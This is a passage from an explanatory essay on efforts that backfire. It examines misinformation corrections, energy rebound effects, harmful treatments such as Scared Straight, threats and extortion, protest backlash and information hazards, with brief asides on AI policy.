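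However, only 33 of the students were conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version with a new group the next spring, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe in the weapons. They suggested that the result may have changed because the Bush administration had moved away from the weapons as its justification for the war, because conservatives cared less about Iraq by then, or because the wording was new. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reports that the backfire did appear again among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, a subset of an already small group.

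*Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reports that corrections backfired in two of the five experiments Nyhan and Reifler had conducted. Nyhan complains that journalists and other researchers turned this into a claim that all corrections are counterproductive, which the experiments didn't show.

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tried to reproduce the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing polarized topics on which the theory predicts a backfire. They found no backfire on any issue.

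Finding no backfire on 52 issues doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the issues were a random sample, one could be 95% confident that corrections backfire on fewer than about 6% of issues like them. The rate for everyday topics is probably lower, since Wood and Porter looked for issues likely to produce backfire. But this kind of experiment could miss a very small backfire, or one confined to a few people.

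A second theory is that corrections backfire by making the false claim more familiar. The correction "apricot seeds do not cure cancer" still mentions apricot seeds and curing cancer together, and people tend to believe things that sound familiar. The main evidence was a study of a leaflet that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Its readers reportedly had a worse opinion of vaccination than people who hadn't seen it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that the study was never published and that an attempt to repeat it failed. They also cite a combined analysis of ten studies that found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the false claim and corrections that didn't. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) also failed to reproduce a later vaccine experiment that had seemed to show a familiarity backfire.

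### How noise can look like backfire

Many reported backfires come from measures that used a single question. In their review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a backfire in 37% of single-question measures, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Single-question measures are noisier because people misread the question, guess, or feel differently on another day.

In studies that question the same people twice, noise can look like a backfire because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, the average is 5, and ratings on two occasions have a correlation of 0.4. People who gave the claim a 1 will on average give it 5 − (0.4 × 4), or 3.4, the second time, even without a correction. If a correction lowers every rating by two points, they will give it 1.4 on average. The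 correction will seem to have strengthened their belief, although it lowered their ratings by two points. With a more reliable question and a correlation of 0.85, they would have given the claim an average of 1.6 without the correction, and the same correction would bring them down almost to zero.

The remedy is a control group that answers twice without seeing a correction. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) used such a group in two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants. They rated 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat, and rated them again three weeks later. None of the claims backfired more among people who had read corrections than among people who hadn't.

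Claims with less reliable ratings seemed to backfire more often, with correlations between reliability and backfire of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. How important people thought the claim was and how strongly they had believed it made no difference, which is evidence against the theory that backfire comes from people defending beliefs they care about.

Regression to the mean can't explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler questioned each student only once and compared groups chosen at random. A more likely weakness is that the result rests on a single question put to 33 conservatives.

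### What the averages measure

Researchers can also disagree about the baseline, as a recent dispute over scientific misinformation shows. In 2023, Chan and Albarracin combined the results of 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this average mixed two different things.

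Chan and Albarracin pooled two measures of a correction's effect, giving the second a minus sign. The first is how far the correction lowers belief among people who have read the misinformation. The second is how much of the misinformation's influence remains after the correction, compared with people who never read the misinformation. Suppose belief in a claim stands at 2 among people who haven't read the misinformation, 6 among people who have read only the misinformation, and 5 among people who have read both it and the correction. The correction lowered belief by one point, but three points of the misinformation's effect remain, so the combined score is (1 − 3) ÷ 2, or −1.

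Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their reply to that article, describe a negative score as a "backfiring effect", but in the example the correction weakened the false belief without eliminating it. They defend the pooled measure partly because most experiments report only one of the two effects, and partly because they take "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief rather than weakening it. That is a reasonable standard for success, but using it to define backfire would treat a partial success as a reversal.

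The correction effect in their data, measured separately, was 0.39 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Even this may be too high, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers don't publish studies in which corrections fail. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) warns against taking any such average at face value, since it nearly always includes bad studies. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

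### How common the effect is

Corrections very rarely increase belief in the claim they correct. Almost all reported exceptions come from subgroups that differ from study to study, such as Republicans with a strong interest in politics or well-informed supporters of Sarah Palin. In 2015, Nyhan and Reifler reported a backfire among people who were very worried about the side effects of vaccines. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that another researcher used the same methods and materials two years later and found no backfire. A real effect may still exist in some small group, but nobody has shown that it occurs reliably. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) therefore advises people not to hold back a correction for fear of backfire.

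Nyhan explains that false beliefs last because corrections usually help only a little and their effect fades, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. This is ordinary failure rather than backfire, because false belief returned to its old level instead of rising above it. Many corrections also miss the people who need them. Around the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

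The verdict might differ for another goal. A health department wants more people to get vaccinated, and *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) cites a trial in which corrections reduced false beliefs about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to have one. A correction might also help a rumour spread if opponents quote the correction to mock it, even if everyone who reads it carefully believes it. The paper looks for this effect in the network of reposts on X, using a Japanese rumour about vaccine "shedding", the idea that vaccinated people give off something that harms others. It reports an uneven decline rather than a backfire.

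### Efficiency that increases energy use

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists now call the loss of expected savings the rebound effect, and measure it as

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose engineers expect new boilers to save a town 100 units of gas. If the town saves only 40, the rebound, R, is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, so 60% of the expected saving is lost. If the town uses 20 units more than it would have with the old boilers, the actual saving is −20 and R is 1.2. Backfire means that R is above 1. When R is between 0 and 1, the town saves less than expected but still uses less energy than it would have with the old boilers.

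Extra use alone pushes R above 1 only if the response is very strong. If a car needs half as much fuel per kilometre, each kilometre is cheaper and its owner may drive more. But fuel use rises only if the owner drives more than twice as far, and most people have neither the time nor the desire to do that. Backfire is more plausible when energy is a large part of the cost of something and demand can grow enormously, as it could for steam power in Jevons's time.

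The owner may also spend the money saved on a flight, and cheaper energy services can make the whole economy grow. These wider effects are much harder to measure. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009) reviewed studies of household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries and put the direct rebound at less than 30% on average. Brockway and colleagues (2021) concluded that economy-wide rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings. Berner and colleagues (2022) estimated that 78% to 101% of the expected savings were lost after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

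The top of that range is just past the point where greater efficiency increases energy use, and estimates for whole economies depend heavily on how economists separate the effects of efficiency from those of other changes. The estimates make it reasonable to doubt that efficiency alone will reduce energy use by much, but they don't establish that it normally increases energy use.

Single programmes can backfire, however. In *Cash for Coolers* (2014), Davis, Fuchs and Gertler used household electricity bills to study a Mexican scheme that helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. New refrigerators reduced a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had predicted, which gives an R of about 0.75. Some of that shortfall may be forecasting error rather than rebound. New air conditioners increased electricity use, a result that doesn't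 depend on a forecast.

The households may have been cooler in summer, so the same purchase could be a success if measured by comfort.

### Scared Straight and other harmful treatments

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers at risk of becoming criminals into a prison to frighten them out of committing crimes. They began in New Jersey in the early 1970s and became popular after a documentary in 1979. *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (Lilienfeld, 2007) describes a randomized trial of the New Jersey programme, reported in 1982, in which teenagers who took part were arrested significantly more often than those who received no treatment.

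In 2003, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Buehler combined seven studies of such programmes. Some studies randomly assigned teenagers to a visit or a comparison group, and others used controlled but less strict methods. The visits multiplied the odds of offending by between 1.6 and 1.7. If 20 in 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, multiplying their odds by 1.65 raises them from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 0.41, so about 29 in 100 would offend after a visit.

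These studies are much better evidence of a tendency than a collection of striking stories. They had comparison groups, so a general rise in crime couldn't explain the result, and different researchers studied programmes of the same kind. But they measured offending more directly than its cause. The teenagers may have admired the prisoners, resented the treatment, or started to think of themselves as future criminals.

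Lilienfeld put Scared Straight on a provisional list of twelve potentially harmful treatments, ten of which he judged probably harmful to some people. A treatment qualified if it had caused lasting harm to clients or others and independent researchers had replicated the finding. He counted slower recovery as harm, which amounts to using the no-effort baseline. But he excluded time and money wasted on useless treatments, because otherwise every treatment except the best would count as harmful.

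Critical incident stress debriefing shows why that baseline matters. Soon after a disaster or accident, a counsellor encourages a group of survivors to talk about their feelings, usually in a single session of three or four hours. In one randomized trial, burn victims who were debriefed had more anxiety and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress 13 months later than those who were only assessed. Most people who receive the treatment nevertheless say it helped. They feel better than they did just after the disaster, but Lilienfeld explains that they would probably have recovered even more without it.

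He is equally careful about figures that make therapy look worse than it is. Estimates often put the share of clients who get worse after psychotherapy at between 3% and 10%, but some of them would have got worse anyway. In a well-known analysis of 475 studies of therapy, 9% of the effects were negative, but some of those may be due to chance, as in the towns whose reading schemes did nothing. Real harm may also be missing from the record, because researchers are reluctant to publish results opposite to those they hoped for, and repeating a trial that seems to have hurt people can be unethical.

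In 2021, Alexander Williams and four colleagues checked the evidence behind the list. They extracted more than 560 statistical results from over 70 studies, according to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'*. The evidence supported the claim that Scared Straight and stress debriefing do harm. Grief counselling seemed unlikely to do harm and may even help. DARE, an American programme that urges schoolchildren to avoid drugs, also seemed unlikely to do harm, but there was no good evidence that it helps. For many other treatments, including boot camps for badly behaved teenagers, there wasn't enough data to tell.

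Those other treatments are not necessarily safe. Lilienfeld included some because of rare disasters rather than trial results. Several children suffocated during "rebirthing", in which therapists wrap a child in blankets and squeeze to imitate birth, and the danger of this is clear without a randomized trial. But among the treatments for which the University of Kansas reports a clear conclusion, the closer look supported the apparent harm in only about half.

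### Merton's and Sieber's mechanisms

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in 1936 why deliberate action has consequences that nobody anticipated, and gave five sources:

- Ignorance: people don't know enough to foresee the result.
- Error: they reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- Immediate interest: they want the first result so much that they don't consider later ones.
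- Basic values: they feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows.
- Self-defeating prediction: announcing a forecast changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true.

Merton stressed that an unanticipated consequence needn't be bad. For example, parents may make friends at the prize-giving for a library's reading scheme. Ignorance and error give no particular reason to expect the opposite of the goal, so they mostly explain ordinary failure and accidental reversals.

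A self-defeating prediction makes the outcome it describes less likely. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would become concentrated in fewer hands while the masses grew poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers to organize, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. Whether that reversed anyone's goal depends on what the socialists wanted. If they wanted workers to be better off, their preaching advanced that goal. If they were counting on growing misery to start a revolution, their preaching made the revolution less likely.

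Sam Sieber, another sociologist, asked the narrower question in *Fatal Remedies* (1981), a book about interventions that produce the reverse of what their authors wanted. He described seven mechanisms, which the library and the valley can illustrate:

| Mechanism | How the effort could reverse its goal |
|---|---|
| Functional disruption | The library moves its popular story hour to make room for the scheme |
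| Exploitation | A games company uses the prize-giving to sell games |
| Goal displacement | Staff care about complete log sheets instead of reading |
| Provocation | Factory owners fight a campaign by attacking the existing pollution limits |
| Classification | The library labels some children "poor readers", and they come to believe it |
| Overcommitment | The campaign promises too much and exhausts its volunteers |
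| Placation | A token filter reassures residents, who stop pressing for real cuts |

Much of this overlaps with mechanisms that now have other names. Goal displacement is close to Goodhart's law, and exploitation includes breeding pests to collect a bounty. Classification is one possible explanation for the results of Scared Straight, if teenagers conclude from a prison visit that adults already see them as criminals.

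Sieber's list is more useful than a general warning about unintended consequences, because each mechanism implies something we can check. If classification is the problem, the same reading lessons should do less harm when the whole class takes them. If overcommitment is the problem, a smaller promise should help. But the list, like Ngo's twelve points about activism, makes failures easy to explain afterwards.

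### "It will only make things worse"

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known warning about such explanations in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He examined two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and found three that recurred. The perversity argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim. The futility argument is that it will change nothing. The jeopardy argument is that it will endanger a valuable earlier achievement.

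Perversity corresponds to reversal, and futility to ordinary failure. Opponents of a reform sometimes make both arguments, although a policy can't leave poverty unchanged and also increase it. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist, but he complained that people assert them far more often than they demonstrate them. He thought this was partly because the argument appeals to opponents, who can share the reformers' goal and sound cleverer than the reformers while still recommending doing nothing.

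The measured cases mostly support him. For several years, many people believed that corrections strengthen false beliefs, which gave them a reason not to correct anything, but the larger experiments found no such effect. Critics of energy efficiency have a stronger argument for near-futility than for perversity. Closer checking removed some of the best-known examples even from Lilienfeld's list, which was compiled by a specialist looking for harm.

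But a familiar argument can still be correct. Hirschman also described reformers' stock arguments, such as the claim that disaster will follow unless everyone acts immediately, and that claim is sometimes true as well. The fact that either side often uses an argument is not evidence for or against a particular programme.

When the documentary made Scared Straight popular in 1979, a critic who predicted that the program would only make things worse would have sounded like one of Hirschman's reactionaries. Three years later, the New Jersey trial showed that this prediction was correct.

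## Adversaries: when someone gains from the opposite outcome

In direct pessimization, somebody wants the harm, whereas nobody who ran Scared Straight wanted more crime. Ngo counts damage to any interest, so his examples of old punishments include flogging, exile, the stocks, and imperial China's practice of executing a criminal's relatives along with the criminal. His larger examples are terrorist attacks, genocide and the bombing of civilians to terrify the survivors.

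Ngo lists threats as a motive alongside sadism, revenge and deterrence. People who make threats want the victim to give something up, and would often rather not do the harm. The motives overlap. Ordinary people mock and gossip to keep their social rank, and Ngo isn't sure their logic differs much from that of a cruel sociopath. The sociopath's cruelty may in turn be a kind of revenge on the world for a terrible childhood.

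The motive affects what would make the person stop. Someone who makes a threat may stop once paid, but a sadist can take the money and carry on. One reader of Ngo's account pointed out that people who retaliate or make threats usually have other goals, so the two sides may be able to reach a deal.

Ngo leaves open where the line falls between means and side effects. The philosopher Michael Bratman explored that line by comparing two bombers. One bombs a school to terrify the enemy, and the other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Suppose a planned troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the children before the bombing. Only the terror bomber has a reason to delay the troops. A fairly practical test of whether an attacker is harming you as a means is therefore whether they would change their plans to keep you in harm's way.

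It doesn't settle every case. Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, noted that even the terror bomber only needs the enemy to *believe*, until the war is over, that the children are dead. Strictly, then, their deaths aren't the means either, though most people would still say the bomber intended them.

### Rivals and opponents

An opponent wants you to lose, whereas a rival wants something other than what you want. Suppose a games company has four plans for the summer, each of which would affect its profit and how much the town's children read.

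| Company's plan | Company's profit (£1,000s) | Change in reading (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| A game for the school bus | 5 | 0 |
| A game for bedtime | 4 | −1 |
| A game based on a children's novel | 3 | +1 |
| A rumour that library books spread lice | −2 | −3 |

The company chooses the game for the bus, and reading doesn't change. If the bedtime game would earn £6,000 instead, the company chooses that and the children read an hour less. Its interests now conflict with the library's, because children can't play and read at the same time. The company still won't spread the rumour, because doing so would lose it money.

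Now suppose a new owner buys the company who hates the librarians and doesn't care about money.

| Owner's plan | Owner's satisfaction | Change in reading (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| A game for the school bus | 0 | 0 |
| A game for bedtime | 1 | −1 |
| A game based on a children's novel | −1 | +1 |
| A rumour that library books spread lice | 3 | −3 |

The owner starts the rumour. If the librarians disprove it, he moves on to the bedtime game, the next worst thing for them. Blocking one plan therefore protects them less than it would if the harm were accidental.

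The difference grows with the number of plans. If there were 1,024, each with a different effect on reading, and profit had nothing to do with reading, the company's choice would be no worse for the library than a random pick, which averages about 1.4 bits on the downward measure used earlier for the true-or-false test. The owner would choose the worst plan for reading and score the full ten bits.

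Sometimes a rival behaves like an opponent. If two libraries compete for a single grant, whatever helps one hurts the other's chances. One way to tell a rival from an opponent is to offer a second grant of the same size. A rival will welcome it, but an opponent will be annoyed that the other library got a grant too.

An opponent also needs information that a rival doesn't. The company only has to know its own profits, but the owner has to know what the librarians value and how each plan would affect it. Suppose he identifies their worst outcome with probability q and otherwise picks a plan at random. The four plans lower reading by 0.75 hours on average, so the expected loss is 3q + 0.75(1 − q). That is 0.75 hours if he knows nothing and three hours if he knows everything. Yudkowsky worries about a machine that contains an exact description of human values for the same reason.

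An opponent who relies on what you say can also be fooled. In the American folk tale, Brer Rabbit begs Brer Fox to do anything except throw him into the briar patch. The fox wants to hurt the rabbit as badly as possible, so he throws him in, and the rabbit, who grew up among briars, runs away. The trick depends on the fox's wish to hurt him, because a fox who only wanted to eat the rabbit would have had no reason to throw him in.

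### How a threat works

Suppose a hacker locks a library's archive of stories written by local children and demands £3,000 to unlock it. Otherwise he will delete it. The library would pay up to £10,000 to avoid losing the stories. Deleting them would cost the hacker the equivalent of £1,000, because it makes the police more likely to catch him. If he keeps his word after a payment, the results in thousands of pounds are:

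| What happens | Library | Hacker |
|---|---|---|
| The library pays | −3 | +3 |
| The library refuses and he deletes the archive | −10 | −1 |
| The library refuses and he gives up | 0 | 0 |

Once the library has refused, the hacker does better by giving up than by deleting the archive, so if the librarians are sure that he cares only about this one case, they should refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treated this as the defining feature of a threat, in which a person says he will do something that he would prefer not to do when the time comes. To be believed, he has to commit himself. The hacker could write a program that deletes the archive on Friday unless the library pays, and prove that he has no other way to stop it.

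The library loses three if it pays and, on average, 10p if it refuses, where p is the chance that he deletes the archive. In a single encounter, it should therefore pay if p is above 30% and refuse if p is below that.

If the hacker always carries out his threats, and a share a of libraries pay, he makes 3a − (1 − a) on each threat, which is positive only if more than a quarter of libraries pay. He can do better with what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. If his program deletes the archive with a probability of only 40%, a library that refuses still loses four on average, so paying three still looks better. But he now loses only 0.4 on average when a library refuses, and he makes a profit if more than about 12% of libraries pay.

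A known policy of refusing to pay can prevent the threat. A hacker who is certain that this library never pays has nothing to gain by threatening it, so the library loses neither the £3,000 ransom nor the £10,000 archive. The policy has to be known, because a hacker who is unaware of it would still make the threat. Paying encourages more threats, because the hacker and everyone he talks to learn that the library pays. A library that pays four such demands has lost £12,000, more than the archive was worth to it.

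The policy can still go badly wrong if the hacker hasn't heard of it, thinks the librarians are bluffing, enjoys deleting things, or wants to frighten other libraries. And if he has already set his program running when the librarians commit themselves never to pay, neither side can back down and both lose. But if a library that pays would receive ten demands, it would lose 30 in total, so it would lose less by refusing as long as hackers carry out fewer than three threats against it.

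Such a policy is also hard to keep when nobody will be watching in future, a problem Reinhard Selten named the chain-store paradox in 1978. A library that knows it is facing its last demand, from a hacker who has committed himself, would rather lose three than ten. Hackers can predict that it will pay, so refusing the second-to-last demand won't protect it from the last one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier demand, so the library has no reason to refuse any of them. Later economists showed that a little doubt can prevent this. If hackers think the librarians might be stubborn enough to refuse however much they lose, even sensible librarians gain by refusing early demands.

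The threat works because the library cares about the stories. If losing them would cost it only £2,000, it would refuse to pay £3,000 even if deletion were certain. An appeal that describes the archive as irreplaceable may bring in donations, but a hacker can also use it to judge how much to demand. If he finds the library through the appeal and deletes the archive, the library's effort to preserve the stories has caused their loss, which meets all four conditions for pessimization. If the library pays, it has lost money but still has the stories. The best defence is probably a second copy, which removes most of the hacker's power, and the librarians don't have to care less or hide how they feel. The same kind of leverage is behind the worry that someone could extort an AI that represents human values.

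Campaigners can also use threats to good effect. Wiblin published highlights from an interview in which Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and works at the AI company Anthropic, describes how animal advocates got companies to promise to use only eggs from cage-free hens. As he tells it, ten protesters would turn up, and the company would make the pledge because it disliked the bad publicity. He says this works only because the change is cheap for the company. If a company broke its promise, protesters came back, which helped make the next threat believable. He estimates that companies have kept about 50% of their pledges, maybe more. A company that cared less about its reputation would have been harder to pressure.

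### How effort creates opponents

People who have never thought about your goal may start to work against it once you make progress. Suppose the valley's existing pollution limits cost the factory owners £80,000 a year. A lobbyist could get the limits scrapped, but she charges £100,000 a year, so the owners don't hire her. Then the residents campaign for stricter limits that would cost the owners another £60,000 a year. Now the lobbyist could save them £140,000 a year, so they hire her, and she gets rid of the old limits as well as the new proposal. The valley ends up dirtier than it would have been without the campaign.

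This assumes the lobbyist can attack the old limits. If she could only block the new ones, the owners would pay £100,000 to save £60,000, so they would leave the campaign alone. The residents could also have asked for less, since a proposal that cost the owners under £20,000 would have kept their total bill below the price of a lobbyist.

Karnofsky thinks opposition is especially common in AI. In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (recorded in July 2025), he contrasts AI with global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, he says, whatever you are trying to do, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite", so it is easier to turn someone against you. But he considers another problem more important. The further ahead people try to judge their effects, the less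 they can tell whether they are doing good or harm, and this would be true even if everyone agreed.

These coalitions often oppose each other's methods but not each other's deeper goals. For instance, most people who disagree about whether to keep powerful AI in few hands want to avoid a disaster. If one side defeats a law that the other proposed, its proposers have failed, but the world may be no more dangerous than it was before the proposal.

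Karnofsky accepts that some people want to give animal welfare a lower priority, but he doesn't think the field has the same disagreement about direction. *How factory farmers block progress* suggests that he understates the opposition. It describes two bills in the US Congress that would strike down state laws on farm animal welfare, and a handful of others that would hinder companies that make alternatives to meat. Striking down the state laws would mostly return animals to the conditions they were in before the laws passed. The bills against meat alternatives go further, because they would hinder something that might have helped animals without any new welfare law. If the campaigns for the state laws provoked these bills, they are a better candidate for a case of reversal than the loss of the laws themselves.

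### Backlash and radical flanks

People often accuse protesters of turning the public against their own cause, so protest is a useful case for studying opposition that an effort has created. Researchers call the more extreme groups in a movement its "radical flank" and disagree about whether these groups help or hurt the moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal-rights group that held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that the group blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat lorries, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

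The radical tactics lowered average support for the first group from 3.94 to 2.99, but they raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. The second experiment, about climate groups, described activists who damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and people became more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. In both experiments, the moderates' gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical *agenda* without radical tactics had little or no effect on support for the moderates.

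Simpson and colleagues attribute the moderates' gain to their contrast with the radicals. People who lobby and sign petitions look reasonable next to people who throw stones, and readers identify with them more. In the first experiment, though, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. If the radical group's goal had been its own popularity, its tactics would have brought about the opposite. But the researchers also asked about the wider cause, including whether people would eat less meat and which climate policies they supported, and found no measurable harm from the radical tactics.

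The comparison was with a second group that used peaceful tactics, rather than with no second group. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favoured a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Outside an experiment, people may hear about them months apart and remember only that "activists" threw stones. A movement's enemies can also try to persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Moderates can try to prevent this by distancing themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reports that moderate climate activists gain public support when they actively do so.

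Evidence from real movements is harder to interpret. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that as radical black organizations became prominent in the United States, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, and he saw no sign of a white backlash in the donations. But a movement can also produce radicals because its moderates are already doing well, so we can't infer from the order of events which caused which.

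Just Stop Oil, a small British group known for disruptive stunts, demanded an end to new licences for North Sea oil and gas. In March 2025 it announced it would stop its protests and claimed it had won. Critics had repeatedly accused it of harming its own cause. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, tested this accusation using surveys and an analysis of news coverage. They found that the group did little to make the public more aware of climate change, but drew attention to the licences and forced politicians to talk about them. It did not turn the public or policymakers against Net Zero, Britain's target for greenhouse gas emissions. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on how harshly the state treats protesters were harder to judge.

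Other studies have found mixed effects from disruptive protests. According to *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026), which examines German news coverage, some found that these protests reduced support for the activists or their proposed policies. Others found no such harm, and some found that the protests made people more concerned about the climate or improved their attitudes to the environment. The results seem to depend partly on the researchers' methods.

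Backlash against protesters therefore seems more common than backlash against their demands. Someone can dislike the people who block a road and still support the policy they want. But most of these studies measure public opinion, which could stay the same in the valley while the owners' lobbyist got the pollution limits scrapped.

### Whether opposition makes reversal likelier

An opponent can make reversal more likely, but it may still be less likely than ordinary failure. Imagine 100 campaigns that would all succeed if nobody resisted them. Opponents block 50 and leave things as they were. In another ten, they block the campaign and also destroy something that existed before it. Opponents cause all ten reversals, but ordinary failure is still five times as common.

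Most opponents of a campaign probably have little reason to do more than block it. A shopkeeper who opposes a new cycle lane wants to keep the parking spaces outside the shop, and has nothing to gain from ripping up the lanes on the other side of town. Reversal becomes more likely when opponents also dislike what you already have, when they can attack it with little extra effort once they have organized, or when they want to make an example of you. A small mistake can also do more harm when someone is waiting to exploit it. None of the studies of protest measures how often opponents stop at blocking a campaign and how often they go on to leave it worse off than when it started, so the claim that they make reversal the *usual* result remains unproven.

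Ngo points out that direct pessimization is risky for the attacker. A regime that tortures its enemies may frighten them, but it can also provoke opposition at home and abroad. The same risk can restrain the company's spiteful owner. The rumour about lice is worth three to him and the bedtime game is worth one. If the library would sue him over the rumour, and he counts the lawsuit as a loss of 2.5, the rumour is worth only 0.5, so he will choose the game. The children then read one hour less instead of three.

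But retaliation can also make things worse. A lawsuit might make the owner so angry that he spreads a second rumour, and the library might answer that one too. Ngo describes such cycles between political parties, between partners who blame each other, and between countries that move from sanctions to war. He even describes them within one person, who procrastinates, responds with harsh self-criticism, and then has to be harsher still. He thinks moral progress consists partly of people agreeing to limit these cycles, through anything from international conventions to local standards of decency.

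## Salience: when drawing attention to a goal helps its opposite

The company owner who spread the rumour about lice wanted to hurt the librarians, but indirect pessimization doesn't require such malice. In Ngo's account, people who care about a goal, X, first have to work out what X is and what affects it. In doing so, they develop concepts, arguments and tools that other people come across and use to bring about not-X for their own reasons.

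His simplest example is a warning against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Biologists fear that our immune systems wouldn't recognize such organisms. Someone who tells the world never to create them may give a listener the idea of doing so.

Ngo thinks this happens most easily when the people who care about X have no good proposals for what others should do about it, because listeners will then mostly use what they learn for other purposes. He also suspects, though he gives no evidence, that tests for dangerous abilities in AI models will help companies develop those abilities faster, even though the tests are meant to keep companies from developing them.

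He adds that fear makes such effects hard to notice. Frightened people feel that something must be done, so they avoid imagining that what they do could make matters worse.

### Arguments that recruit opponents

An argument that X leads to Y gives people who dislike Y a reason to oppose X. Ngo's example is the claim that higher education makes people more progressive, which gives people who dislike progressive politics a reason to limit higher education. This holds even if X only makes Y more likely. If going to university raises the chance that someone becomes progressive by five percentage points, not going lowers it by the same amount, so people who like progressive politics have a weak reason to expand higher education and people who dislike it have an equally weak reason to limit it.

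Whether the argument does harm depends on how many people it can still move in each direction. Suppose the librarians tell the town's 1,000 voters that children who read a lot tend to leave for university. 600 voters like the idea, and 400 want children to stay. But 500 of the 600 already support the reading scheme, so the argument can win over only 100 more. Among the 400, 300 had no objection to the scheme until now. If a fifth of those 100 and a fifth of those 300 change their minds, the librarians gain 20 supporters and 60 opponents, although most voters like the consequence they advertised.

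In general, let p be the share of people who like Y, s the share of those who already support X, and a the share of the rest whom the argument persuades. Let q, o and b be the corresponding figures for people who dislike Y and might oppose X. The argument gains more opponents than supporters if

q(1 − o)b > p(1 − s)a

This is most likely when campaigners choose the benefit their own supporters value most, because most people who value it have already joined. The librarians could avoid the problem by saying that reading helps children do well at school, since hardly anyone dislikes that. Until the 60 new opponents get the scheme cancelled, the librarians have only lost an argument. Many opponents may never try, because a parent who wants the children to stay can still like books for other reasons.

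Combining several causes can make this worse. Ngo complains about activists who present every struggle for justice as one struggle, because this gives people who disagree with them about one issue a reason to disagree about the rest. If 60% of people support each of five causes, and support for each is independent of support for the others, only about 8% support all five. In practice, people who support one cause are more likely to support the others, so the true figure would be higher, but it can't be more than 60%.

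### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general category in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. The information can be detailed, such as the genome of a deadly virus, or just an idea. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where the facts are already public and the danger comes from drawing attention to them. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm, and defenders who constantly talk about one of them do part of that search for him.

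Public warnings about a weapon seem to have drawn an enemy's attention to it at least once. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a journalist who had bought one of the group's computers in Kabul, published the memo in The Atlantic in 2004. As far as anyone knows, the programme that followed never produced a usable weapon of mass destruction. The warnings may therefore have done more good than harm if they also led governments to prepare.

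### Steering asteroids

In Ngo's asteroid example, the danger comes from a tool. The example goes back to a dispute in the 1990s, when the astronomers Sagan and Ostro argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) against building a system to deflect asteroids before anyone had found one to deflect. An impact that would wreck civilization happens every few hundred thousand years, so they put the chance of one in the next century at about one in 5,000. They thought the chance of a comparable disaster through misuse of the technology was unknown "but probably much higher". They had in mind a future Hitler, a religious fanatic trying to hasten Judgement Day, or technicians who make a mistake.

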